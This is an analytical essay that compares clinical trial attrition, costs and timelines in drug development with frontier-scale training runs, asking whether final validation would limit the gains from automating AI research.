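# Clinical Trial Attrition and Frontier Training Runs: Is Final Validation the Bottleneck in Automated AI Research?

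## Two pipelines and the question they raise

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, learn what works mostly by experiment. A researcher changes the recipe for training a model, trains a small model with the new recipe, and checks whether it beats one trained with the old recipe. The company tests helpful changes at larger scale and uses some of them in the next model it releases. AI systems now do part of this work. If they come to do nearly all of it, and small experiments cost almost nothing, will progress speed up, or will it be limited by the few training runs large enough to settle what works?

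A new drug has to pass a series of trials in people before doctors can prescribe it. The trials take years, most candidates fail in them, and faster laboratory work has done little to change that. The drug industry calls this loss of candidates from stage to stage attrition. Frontier-scale training runs, which use about as much computing as training the largest models of their time, may limit AI research in the same way. If so, automating everything that comes before them would help less than it seems to.

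Automation has got furthest with the early steps. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) says that current systems can do software engineering for AI research, build datasets and tinker open-endedly to improve a defined score, but cannot yet carry out research projects from start to finish. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that small experiments would gain more from automation than large ones. Most of the cost of a small experiment is the time someone spends coding it, and an AI can take over that work. The researchers were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a large one.

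### From target to approved drug

A drug project usually begins with a target, most often a protein that seems to play a part in a disease. Scientists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then alter it until it is potent and stable enough to count as a candidate. They then run preclinical tests in cells and animals, largely to learn whether the candidate is toxic and at what dose. Researchers seldom lack ideas in these early stages. In *AI After Drug Development*, a conversation published by Asterisk about machine learning in the field, one practitioner says most of the industry's problems are at the clinical stage, where testing each idea is enormously expensive.

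In the United States, a developer must submit an Investigational New Drug application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving a candidate drug to people. According to FDA's *Step 3*, the application must include results from animals, manufacturing details, plans for the proposed studies, and data from any earlier research in humans. The agency has 30 days to review it and can put the trial on hold. According to Ohio State University's *Drug Development Process*, recruitment cannot start until those 30 days have passed or the developer has met all of the agency's requests.

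Three phases of trials come next. Phase I tests how the drug behaves in the human body and how much of it people can tolerate. It lasts several months and enrolls 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, though researchers test cancer drugs in patients with the relevant cancer. Phase II tests whether the drug seems to help with the disease and what side effects it has in patients. It enrolls up to several hundred patients and lasts from several months to two years. The FDA considers Phase II studies too small to show that a drug is beneficial, and researchers use them largely to design Phase III.

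Phase III tests whether the drug helps a particular group of patients. It enrols 300 to 3,000 of them and lasts one to four years, long enough for rarer side effects to show up. If the results are good, the developer files a New Drug Application, which Biotility's *Drug Development Overview* describes as the full story of the drug from the preclinical data onward. FDA reviewers then decide whether to approve the drug. Safety monitoring continues after approval, which the FDA calls Phase 4. A handbook from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, calls clinical research the longest and most expensive step of the process.

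Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that trials are used both to validate treatments and to learn about them. Large Phase III trials mostly test whether a treatment works under defined conditions. Early trials are small and fairly quick, and researchers mostly use them to learn how a compound and a disease behave in humans, which animal studies reveal only imperfectly. Another essay from Asimov Press, which published Teslo's piece, goes further and treats the clinic as a central part of discovery. Similarly, an AI company can learn things from a large training run that it was not looking for when it planned the run.

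### From idea to released model

Compute is the amount of calculation that a piece of work takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions.

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that pretraining loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

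A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to training resources. Researchers fit it to smaller runs and use it to predict the loss of a larger one, though how far to trust such predictions is a separate and large question. A common form is L = E + A·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is compute, E is the floor that loss approaches as compute grows, and A and b are fitted constants. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would shrink the part of the loss above E by about 11%.

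An idea for a better model, whether it concerns the network's design, the data or the training procedure, is first tested in small experiments, which need little enough compute to run in large numbers. Ideas that do well are tested in larger experiments. Before the final training run, a company may do a de-risking run, a medium or large trial run that checks whether the planned ingredients work together. The final training run then produces the released model, which Denain and Wu (2026) call "the model with a name" in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. In their account, the work before the final run also includes making synthetic data and training models that are never released.

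The final training run has two parts. In pretraining, which sets the loss, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text and other data. Post-training then makes the model useful. It includes both training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that scores well. Post-training can matter a great deal. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, although o3 was much more capable. Post-training is also less orderly than a single run. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, written in 2025, describes developers training many checkpoints (saved copies of a model) step by step, and sometimes merging them, to add one ability after another without harming the others. Developers then test the model's capability and safety before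 releasing it.

Automated research systems also test ideas in small experiments before committing to large ones. *AutoRL* (2026), which presents a team of AI agents for running reinforcement learning, surveys several such systems. One of them, ImproveAnyTask, tries out its changes on small data samples and short training runs before it starts full post-training. Another, AutoLLM-Research, learns to choose configurations for compute-heavy runs from rough experiments that use little compute. Even when no human is involved, a limited budget still forces a choice about which ideas to test at full scale.

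The two pipelines differ in what their final stage produces. The drug exists before Phase III begins, and the trial yields only knowledge about it. An AI company's final training run both tests the recipe and produces the model, so the company would have to carry it out even if it could already predict the results fully from small experiments.

### When a late stage limits the whole

*The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares AI drug discovery to seven lanes of traffic feeding into one slow toll booth, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota. In operations terms, the booth is the binding constraint, the stage whose capacity or speed sets the output of the whole pipeline.

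An example with invented numbers shows when a stage has this effect. If a drug company can afford K large trials a year and a share p of them succeed, it gets K × p new drugs a year. Ten trials with a one-in-five chance of success give two drugs. If AI multiplies the candidates waiting for a trial by a hundred, the company can still afford only ten trials, so it still gets two drugs unless the wider choice lets it pick better candidates and raise p. Whether it can do that depends on predictive validity, meaning how closely the results of a cheap early test track the result that matters later. With perfect early tests, the company would get ten drugs a year, and could get more only by paying for more trials.

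Waiting time adds a second limit. If the laboratory work takes four years and the trials take eight, eliminating the laboratory work cuts the total from twelve years to eight, a speed-up of one and a half times. A company can partly compensate by running many projects in parallel, but that doesn't help where each round has to learn from the one before. Teslo sees such a loop in medicine, "only as fast as its slowest component," because better AI models of human biology need data from human trials, which can't be rushed.

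A late stage is most likely to limit a whole pipeline, then, when these conditions hold:

1. Each attempt at the stage is expensive and slow.
2. Many candidates fail there.
3. Earlier and cheaper tests predict its result poorly.
4. Nobody can shorten the stage, share one attempt among several candidates, or bypass it.

The comparison between clinical trials and training runs depends on these conditions. They are not equally important, and some can hold without the others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in an interview that as AI gets better at designing drugs, trials will be much faster and might take a year. Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even if a drug were almost sure to work, its trial would still have to enrol patients and wait for their bodies to metabolise the drug and for the illness to run its course. The first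 and fourth conditions can therefore hold back a pipeline in which hardly anything fails. A high failure rate does little harm at a stage that is quick and cheap. If good early tests exist and developers use them, most failures will happen early, so many late failures are a sign that the third condition holds.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the third condition in AI with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might save about 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but do the work of four times as much compute in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A researcher who saw only the small result might well drop a good idea. The opposite error, pursuing an idea that helps a lot in small models but much less in large ones, would waste a large run.

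The fourth condition has several parts, and the two industries may differ on each. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that training consists partly of calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening any single experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. Drug developers can partly avoid their own delay by using surrogate endpoints, which are early biological signs that stand in for a later outcome such as a stroke or a fracture. Similarly, AI developers can use a scaling law to forecast the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet. Sharing one test among several ideas looks easier in AI. A Phase III trial typically judges one candidate treatment, whereas a final training run can include dozens of new ideas, though if the model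 disappoints it may be hard to tell which of them caused the problem.

Much of the debate about AI research limits concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement by writing better AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the sceptic's case that machine learning is an empirical subject, experiments need compute, and past a certain point having more AI researchers to code them makes no difference. The essay itself argues that there is a good chance compute will not become a bottleneck until late in the process. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* separates two obstacles, the limit that fixed compute puts on how many experiments can run in parallel and the time it takes to train each new generation. A large clinical trial is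 both the decisive experiment and the long wait. In AI the two obstacles can occur separately, since a firm might lack compute for large experiments but lose hardly any time to its final training runs, or the reverse.

### Who has made the comparison

Most writers who compare the two industries have focused on something other than the pace of research. The most direct comparison is *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a physician's essay from 2024. It estimates that quality and safety measures make up roughly 50–90% of research and development costs in drug development, against what appear to be low single-digit percentages at AI companies, and concludes that AI has reversed the priorities of a mature industry. The essay is about how much care AI companies take. It says little about pace, partly because its drug figure counts clinical trials as safety spending, while the final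 training run, the closest equivalent in AI, would not be counted that way.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came close to the comparison in December 2026, though he did not liken a training run to a trial. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* reports that he named computing power and institutions as limits on how far AI can accelerate science, and said that a drug candidate found within weeks would still face trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval.

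Surveys of automated science tend to put computing and medicine at opposite ends of a scale of suitability for AI-led research. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) calls the computational and formal sciences the most favourable fields, because machines can run, replay and check code, proofs and datasets relatively easily. Clinical research is at the other end because its feedback is slow and expensive. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, makes a similar contrast between mathematics and program search, where checking an answer costs almost nothing, and biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites the recent AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and credits proof-checking languages such as Lean with removing a critical bottleneck in mathematics.

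A computer can check in minutes that the code for a new training method runs, and in hours or days that the method helps a small model. But asking whether it will still help at a thousand times the compute is much more like asking whether a drug that worked in mice will work in people. It therefore seems too quick to group AI research with mathematics and reject the comparison with drugs from the start.

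## How drugs fail in clinical trials, and what the trials cost

About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market by the most widely cited estimate, and one in fifteen by a more recent count. The industry calls this figure the likelihood of approval, meaning the share of drugs entering Phase I that regulators eventually approve. Published estimates range from below 7% to above 20%, and analysts can produce nearly all of that range from a single database by changing how they count.

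### How many drugs get through

The one-in-ten figure comes from Hay, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs*. They followed 4,451 drugs from 835 companies between 2003 and 2011, using the commercial database BioMedTracker. For each phase, they divided the number of projects that moved on by the number that either moved on or stopped, leaving out those still in progress. They found that 64.5% of projects passed Phase I, 32.4% passed Phase II and 60.1% passed Phase III, and that the FDA approved 83.2% of the applications that followed. Multiplying the four rates gives 10.4%.

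Later figures from the same database are lower. In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, Chancellor (2024) lists 9.6% in a 2016 update, 7.9% in a report on 2011–2020 published with the trade association BIO, and 6.7% for 2014–2023. In that last period, 47.3% of projects in Phase I passed, as did 28.0% of those in Phase II and 55.0% of those in Phase III, and regulators approved 91.8% of applications.

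Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, reported a higher figure, 13.8%, from a larger set of trials covering more than 21,000 compounds. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, reported 11.8% for 1,442 drugs that large companies had developed themselves and first tested in people between 1995 and 2007. The table combines Phase III with regulatory review because Wong and colleagues report the two together.

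| Source | What it counts | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III and review | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | Each drug for each disease | 64.5% | 32.4% | 50.0% | 10.4% |
| Hay and colleagues | Each drug's most advanced disease | 66.5% | 39.5% | 58.4% | 15.3% |
| Wong and colleagues | Each drug for each disease, with gaps filled in | 66.4% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 13.8% |
| DiMasi and colleagues | Each drug, large companies only | 59.5% | 35.5% | 56.1% | 11.8% |
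| Chancellor | Each drug for each disease | 47.3% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 6.7% |

Part of the spread depends on what counts as one attempt, because companies often test the same drug against several diseases. Hay and colleagues give the example of an antibody that reaches Phase III for four cancers and wins approval for one. Counting drugs gives one success in one attempt, while counting drug-disease pairs gives one in four. Counting only the leading disease also inflates the success rate, because when a drug fails in that disease, the database relabels the next one as the leading disease. The rate per drug is more useful for estimating whether a molecule will ever become a medicine, and the rate per pair for estimating how much trial work goes into each success.

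Missing records make an even bigger difference. When a database shows a drug in Phase I and Phase III but has no Phase II trial for it, Wong and colleagues assume that the drug passed a Phase II trial the database missed, and count a success. Earlier analysts counted only the transitions they could see, which leaves out many of these successes. On Wong and colleagues' own data, the older method gives an overall success rate of 6.9%, half their preferred figure of 13.8%, while counting only each drug's leading disease gives 21.6%. Multiplying their three phase rates gives about 23% rather than the overall 13.8%, because they count a project still running in Phase II as a success for Phase I but drop it from the overall rate.

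Approval rates also depend on the mix of drugs in the sample. In Hay and colleagues' data, cancer projects had a 6.7% chance of approval, compared with 12.1% for all others. Reformulations and combinations of existing medicines had a 20.0% chance, compared with 7.5% for new molecules, so a sample with many of them will have a higher overall rate. Chancellor finds that rates range from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.5% for respiratory disease, and thinks the growing share of cancer projects is pulling the average down.

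The BioMedTracker series, whose method has stayed fairly constant, suggests that drug development has become less successful. But a McKinsey analysis that BioPharma Dive reported shows a partial recovery, with success falling from a high of 16.4% in the late 1990s to a low of 7.5% in 2008–2011, then rising to 11.6% in 2012–2014. Some of the recent decline may reflect better management. Chancellor finds that Phase I success fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to under 40% in 2021–2023, and explains that companies now often enrol patients in Phase I and look for early signs that the drug works, so they can abandon a weak candidate before paying for larger trials. This would be good news if Phase III success had risen as a result, but it has fallen too.

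### Why they fail, and why Phase II is the hardest step

A drug can fail because it doesn't work, because it harms people, or because the company no longer expects to make money from it. Published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2016, *Failure of investigational drugs in late-stage clinical development and publication of trial results* tracked 640 new drugs that had reached late-stage trials, of which 344 failed. Inadequate efficacy accounted for 57% of the failures, safety concerns for 17% and commercial reasons for 22%.

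In these datasets, a project fails a phase whenever the company stops there, even if the trial met its goals. Companies sometimes stop for commercial reasons, which Chancellor describes as a particular problem in cancer, where many companies pursue similar drugs and only the most distinctive have much of a market. Roughly a fifth of late failures are commercial, and these are weak evidence about whether the science was right.

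Phase II has the lowest success rate in every row of the table, though only by a small margin in Wong and colleagues' figures. Animal studies remove many of the most toxic candidates before Phase I, but a drug's first proper test of efficacy usually comes in Phase II. Lack of efficacy, the most common cause of failure, therefore tends to show up there first, and the weakest candidates are gone by Phase III.

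The variation between diseases supports this explanation. Hay and colleagues found that Phase I success rates were fairly similar across diseases, while Phase II rates ranged from 26.3% for cardiovascular drugs to 45.9% for infectious diseases. The Phase II rate for rheumatoid arthritis was only 15.9%, though the sample was small. Phase II rates would probably vary much less with the biology of the disease if the phase were mainly an administrative hurdle.

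Using biomarkers (measurable signs such as a gene variant) to select patients may raise a drug's chance of success. Wong and colleagues found an overall success rate of 10.3% for trials that selected patients this way and 5.5% for trials that did not. The comparison can't show that biomarkers caused the difference, because researchers can use them only where they already understand something about the disease, and that understanding could itself make success more likely.

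Regulators stop comparatively few drugs, because companies apply for approval only after seeing their own Phase III results, and most failures have happened by then. Review can still cause delay. According to Hay and colleagues, the FDA approved only 56.9% of applications at the first attempt but 86.2% by the third, and a first refusal delayed eventually successful drugs by an average of 15 months. Among refused drugs that companies later gave up on, the FDA had cited efficacy or safety in 83% of cases. The main obstacle is therefore the trials, and much faster review would not remove most of the failures.

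### How long trials take and what they cost

DiMasi and colleagues asked ten multinational companies, in confidence, about their spending on 106 randomly selected drugs. In 2013 dollars, the average cost per drug entering each phase was $25.3 million for Phase I, $58.6 million for Phase II and $255.4 million for Phase III. Phase III cost ten times as much as Phase I, up from about six times in the group's previous study.

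Phase I lasted 33 months on average, Phase II 38 and Phase III 45. The Phase I and Phase II averages exceed the FDA's typical ranges, probably because the FDA describes individual studies, while a phase can contain several. The phases overlapped. On average, Phase II began 20 months after Phase I started, Phase III began 30 months later, and the company applied for approval 31 months after that. Review took another 16 months, so the time from first human test to approval averaged 96.8 months, or about eight years.

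Investors who put a dollar into a drug ten years before it can be sold could have earned a return elsewhere, so economists add the forgone return to the drug's cost, a step called capitalisation. DiMasi and colleagues use a rate of 10.5% a year after inflation, which turns a dollar spent ten years before approval into about $2.70. Their total per approved drug, including spending on failures, is $1,395 million before capitalisation and $2,558 million after it, so forgone returns make up 45% of the capitalised total. Their abstract prints $2,588 million, but the body of the paper and the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development's *Tufts CSDD briefing on RD cost study* (2014) both give the lower figure.

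Clinical trials account for $965 million of the $1,395 million, or 69%. Capitalisation lowers their share to 57%, because money spent before the trials forgoes returns for longer. Either share can be compared with the share of AI development spending that goes to final training runs, provided both use the same kind of accounting.

DiMasi and colleagues' $2.6 billion estimate is disputed. It rests on data that outsiders cannot check, and the Tufts centre receives some of its funding from drug companies. Estimates based on public filings are lower. US-listed companies report their research spending to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the filings are detailed enough to track spending on 63 of the 355 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2018. With an allowance for failures and the same 10.5% return, the average cost per drug is $1.3 billion and the median is $985 million,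 in 2018 dollars. DiMasi and colleagues' estimate is $2.8 billion when converted to 2018 dollars.

Different samples explain some of the difference. The filings mostly cover smaller companies and include many drugs for rare diseases, whereas DiMasi and colleagues surveyed large multinationals. But assumptions matter at least as much. The lower estimate uses Wong and colleagues' success rates. Substituting Hay and colleagues' rates, with nothing else changed, raises the average to almost $2.0 billion.

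The other large difference is in spending before human trials, which companies often don't assign to individual drugs. For the 19 drugs whose filings show it directly, this spending was typically about 12% of the capitalised cost, against 43% in DiMasi and colleagues' estimate. Applying the 43% share to all 63 drugs would raise the average to $2.2 billion, so either change alone closes roughly half the gap. The true share is probably between 12% and 43%, because filings tend to miss early work and DiMasi and colleagues' figure relies on companies' aggregate budgets. This share limits how much money AI could save by speeding up discovery.

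### Working out the cost of one approval

Most of these estimates use the same arithmetic. Paul and colleagues published an influential version in 2010, and IQVIA's *A new look at R&D productivity* sets out its steps. The analyst starts from one approved drug and uses success rates to work backwards to the number of projects needed at each earlier stage, then multiplies each number by the cost per project at that stage and adds the cost of capital.

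*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives Paul and colleagues' success rates as 51% for discovery, 69% for preclinical work, 12.8% for the clinical phases together and 91% for the final submission. At these rates, one approval requires about 24 discovery projects, 12 preclinical candidates, 8.6 drugs entering Phase I and 1.1 submissions.

In general, if a project at stage i costs c_i and has a probability P_i of getting from the start of that stage all the way to approval, then a company needs 1/P_i projects at that stage for each approval. The expected cost per approval is the sum over all stages:

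C = c_1/P_1 + c_2/P_2 + … + c_n/P_n

An early stage can therefore cost a lot even when each project is cheap, because so many projects have to pass through it. Here is the calculation for the clinical phases, with DiMasi and colleagues' numbers:

| Stage | Cost per drug | Chance of approval from here | Drugs needed per approval | Cost per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | $25.3m | 11.8% | 8.5 | $214m |
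| Phase II | $58.6m | 19.9% | 5.0 | $295m |
| Phase III | $255.4m | 56.1% | 1.8 | $456m |
| All clinical phases | | | | $965m |

Work before human trials adds $430 million per approval, or about $51 million for each drug that enters Phase I.

If AI made everything before Phase I free without making the candidates any better, the cost per approval would fall from $1,395 million to $965 million, a saving of 31%. A company with a fixed budget could put the savings into more trials and get about 45% more approved drugs.

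Suppose instead that discovery costs what it does today but produces better candidates, so that Phase II success rises by ten percentage points, from 35.5% to 45.5%. Each approval would then need 6.6 drugs entering Phase I, down from 8.5. Spending per approval on Phase II and all earlier work would shrink in proportion, while spending on Phase III would stay the same. The total cost per approval would fall by 15%, to about $1,188 million. This works only if the extra drugs that pass Phase II are as good as the others. If a company raised its Phase II success rate by lowering its standards, the failures would move to Phase III, where they cost over four times as much.

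| Change | Cost per approval | Saving | Saving after capitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,395m | – | – |
| Free discovery and preclinical work | $965m | 31% | 43% |
| Phase II success up ten points | $1,188m | 15% | 17% |
| No failures in human trials | $390m | 72% | 77% |

Making discovery free saves about twice as much as the ten-point improvement in Phase II. But free discovery is the largest saving possible at that stage, whereas ten points is a moderate improvement, worth about as much as halving all spending before Phase I. Under the lower estimate of early spending, which comes from company filings, free discovery would save only about 12% of the capitalised cost, and the ten-point improvement might well save more.

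At the other, hypothetical limit, no drug would fail in human trials, and a company would pay to take only one drug through each phase. About $626 million of the $965 million clinical bill is spent on drugs that never reach patients outside a trial, so better prediction of which candidates will work could in principle save much more than cheaper discovery. How much of this saving is achievable depends on how well preclinical tests predict human results.

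These estimates assume that money is the only limit. If trial sites or suitable patients are scarce, making discovery free would produce no extra drugs. Raising the Phase II success rate by ten percentage points would still produce 28% more approvals from the same number of Phase II trials, provided there was enough capacity to run the additional Phase III trials.

### How much faster it could get

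The same reasoning applies to time. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process whose parts follow one another. If that part takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. However large s becomes, S can never exceed 1/(1 − f), because the rest of the process takes as long as it did before.

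DiMasi and colleagues put the average time from making a compound to first testing it in people at 31.2 months. Trials and review take another 96.8 months, for a total of 128, so the preclinical share f is 0.24. Doubling the speed of preclinical work would make the whole process 1.14 times faster, and a tenfold increase would make it 1.28 times faster. If preclinical work took no time at all, the process would be only 1.32 times faster, because trials and review would still take eight years. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the first few doublings. Halving the time spent on trials and review, with no change to preclinical work, would make the process 1.6 times faster.

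This calculation leaves out the search for a target and a promising compound. DiMasi and colleagues start the clock when chemists first make the compound, because they found that the earlier search varied too much and had no clear starting point. If that search took three years, eliminating all the work before Phase I would make the whole process 1.7 times as fast. The search would have to take about five and a half years for eliminating that work to double the speed.

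There is already some evidence of what happens when the work before human trials speeds up. Between two successive studies by DiMasi and colleagues, the average time from making a compound to testing it in people fell by 40%, from 52 months to 31. The time from first human test to approval grew by six and a half months over the same period, even though the FDA reviewed applications faster. The total time from compound to approved drug fell by 10%.

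## Why faster drug discovery has not removed the clinical bottleneck

Between 1950 and 2010, the tools for finding drugs became enormously cheaper, but the cost of each new drug rose about a hundredfold after inflation. Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst studying the drug industry, and three co-authors described the trend in a 2012 paper. They called it Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady improvement of computer chips. The paper found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. Sixty years at that rate is nearly seven halvings, or a factor of about a hundred.

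Over the same period, many steps in drug discovery became much faster or cheaper. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein had fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. If these steps had been the bottleneck, companies should have got many more drugs for their money.

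The 2012 paper offered four explanations, which Scannell still largely defends. New drugs have to beat a growing stock of good, cheap older ones. Regulators have become more cautious, especially since the thalidomide disaster. Companies got used to solving problems with more money and staff. They also overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances of succeeding in patients, which is the explanation most relevant to AI.

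### The trend since 2010

The decline in R&D productivity has stopped but not clearly reversed. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* describes a modest upturn after 2010, as yearly approvals in the United States roughly doubled from their earlier range of 20 to 30. Each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. In a later interview with Lubroth, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell said the number of drugs per dollar had "bumped around flat" since 2010. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007, and half were for rare diseases.

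The number of drug candidates has grown faster than the number of approvals. According to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*, drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025. The total then dipped to 22,940 at the start of 2026, partly because the data firm Citeline changed how it collects its figures. Companies added 4,488 new candidates in 2025, according to SCI's *Pharma R&D*.

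Costs at the largest companies have kept rising. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. The expected return on research spending fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.5% in 2019, then recovered to 7.0% by 2025. Most of that recovery came from GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes, without which the 2025 return would be 2.9%.

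### Why a better test can beat more tests

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model of drug research to explain how results could get worse while the tools improved so much. They treat research as a search for rare good candidates, in which a company can test thousands of molecules cheaply but can afford human trials for only a few.

In the model, every candidate has a true clinical value, R, which only human trials can reveal, and a score, Y, on some cheaper early test. Across all candidates, both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them, ρ, is the test's predictive validity. If ρ is 1, the test ranks candidates exactly as patients would; if ρ is 0, the ranking is random. A candidate is good if R exceeds a threshold r, and the company advances it if Y exceeds a threshold y. The company wants to know what share of the candidates it advances are good:

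PPV = P(R ≥ r and Y ≥ y) / P(Y ≥ y)

Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. The number of candidates tested affects it through y. To advance only candidates from the top 1 in 1,000, a company has to test about 1,000 for each one it picks. With ten times the testing capacity, it can pick the same number from the top 1 in 10,000.

Suppose that one candidate in a hundred is good. The model then gives these shares of good candidates among those the company advances:

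| Correlation with clinical value | 1,000 tested per pick | 10,000 tested per pick | 100,000 tested per pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

A company that screens 1,000 candidates per pick with a test whose correlation is 0.5 will make good picks 23% of the time. It can raise this to 35% either by screening ten times as many candidates or by improving the correlation to 0.6. The advantage of improving the test is clearer when the test is worse. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the share of good picks from 8% to 14%, which would otherwise require screening about sixty times as many candidates.

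Scannell and Bosley find that, across much of the range they examined, a gain of 0.1 in correlation often helps more than a tenfold increase in testing, and sometimes as much as a hundredfold increase. They suspect that many drug researchers would regard a difference of 0.1 as small, or lost in experimental noise. Extra testing helps most when the test is already good, so a company that both improves its tests and runs more of them benefits more than the sum of the two separate improvements.

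Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good one. In another of their examples, a tenth of all candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. With one test at a correlation of 0.9, a company has to screen 14 candidates to find a good one. With two tests at 0.7 it has to screen 33, and with three at 0.6 it has to screen 70, because every imperfect test rejects some good candidates. A second test can even make the selection worse if it mostly repeats the first one's errors. It helps most when its errors are unrelated to the first test's, which is why a drug that works in several very different animal models is more likely to succeed than one that works in several similar ones.

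*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, reports that antibiotic researchers around 1930 got more out of testing a few hundred compounds in infected animals than their successors around 2000 got from testing about ten million against isolated bacterial proteins. A new test made a large difference for hepatitis C. Companies could hardly work on drugs that attack the virus directly until scientists found a way to make its genetic material copy itself reliably in cultured cells. Chemists could then test compounds on those cells, and effective drugs followed.

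Scannell and Bosley also suggest why the average quality of tests may have declined. Good laboratory models of stomach acid led to good ulcer drugs, which became cheap generics and left little reason to look for more. Researchers then moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, where the models are poor. These models stay in use for decades because they haven't led to drugs good enough to end the search. Companies have little incentive to build better models. A firm can patent a molecule, but once early trials show that a target works, competitors can pursue the same target without having paid for the model used to find it.

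This account of the decline is a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because companies rarely test rejected candidates in people, so nobody can measure the correlation across a fair sample. Scannell has also sold consulting services to firms that commercialise disease models. But the central result is mathematical and doesn't depend on biology, so it would also apply to small machine-learning experiments, to the extent that they predict frontier-scale results imperfectly and good ideas are rare.

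AI can help a company move across the table, by letting it design and screen more molecules against the same laboratory model, or down the table, by predicting more accurately what will happen in patients. Scannell told Lubroth that an AI trained on bad laboratory models would only produce wrong answers faster, but he was enthusiastic about firms that start with human data or realistic assays and use AI to get more out of them.

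### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

Jayatunga and colleagues made the first systematic count of clinical results for drugs from biotech companies built around AI in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). By December 2023, 24 of these companies' molecules had completed Phase I, and 21 had succeeded, according to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*. Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024) gives the historical Phase I success rate as 40–65% and reports that about 40% of the AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase II, from a small sample.

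The Phase I result is probably not due to chance. Even with only 24 molecules, a standard 95% interval runs from about 69% to 96%, entirely above the historical range. The mix of molecules could still explain part of the result. Before 2020, most AI molecules in trials were existing compounds that companies had repurposed for a new disease. Researchers often already know that such compounds are reasonably safe, and Phase I mainly tests safety.

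The Phase II rate is much less remarkable, since estimates for drugs in general range from 28% to 58%. One would expect roughly this result if AI has become good at designing molecules but not yet at choosing their targets. A well-designed molecule is likely to be absorbed, tolerated and stable in the body, but it will help patients only if its target drives the disease. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Jayanth hopes that later trials will improve too, because many AI companies are now working on disease biology and target selection.

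If both rates held up and AI-discovered drugs did no better than others after Phase II, about 18% of those entering trials would be approved, compared with 6.7% in Chancellor's recent figures for all drugs. That would be a large improvement, but each successful drug would still spend as long in trials as successful drugs do now.

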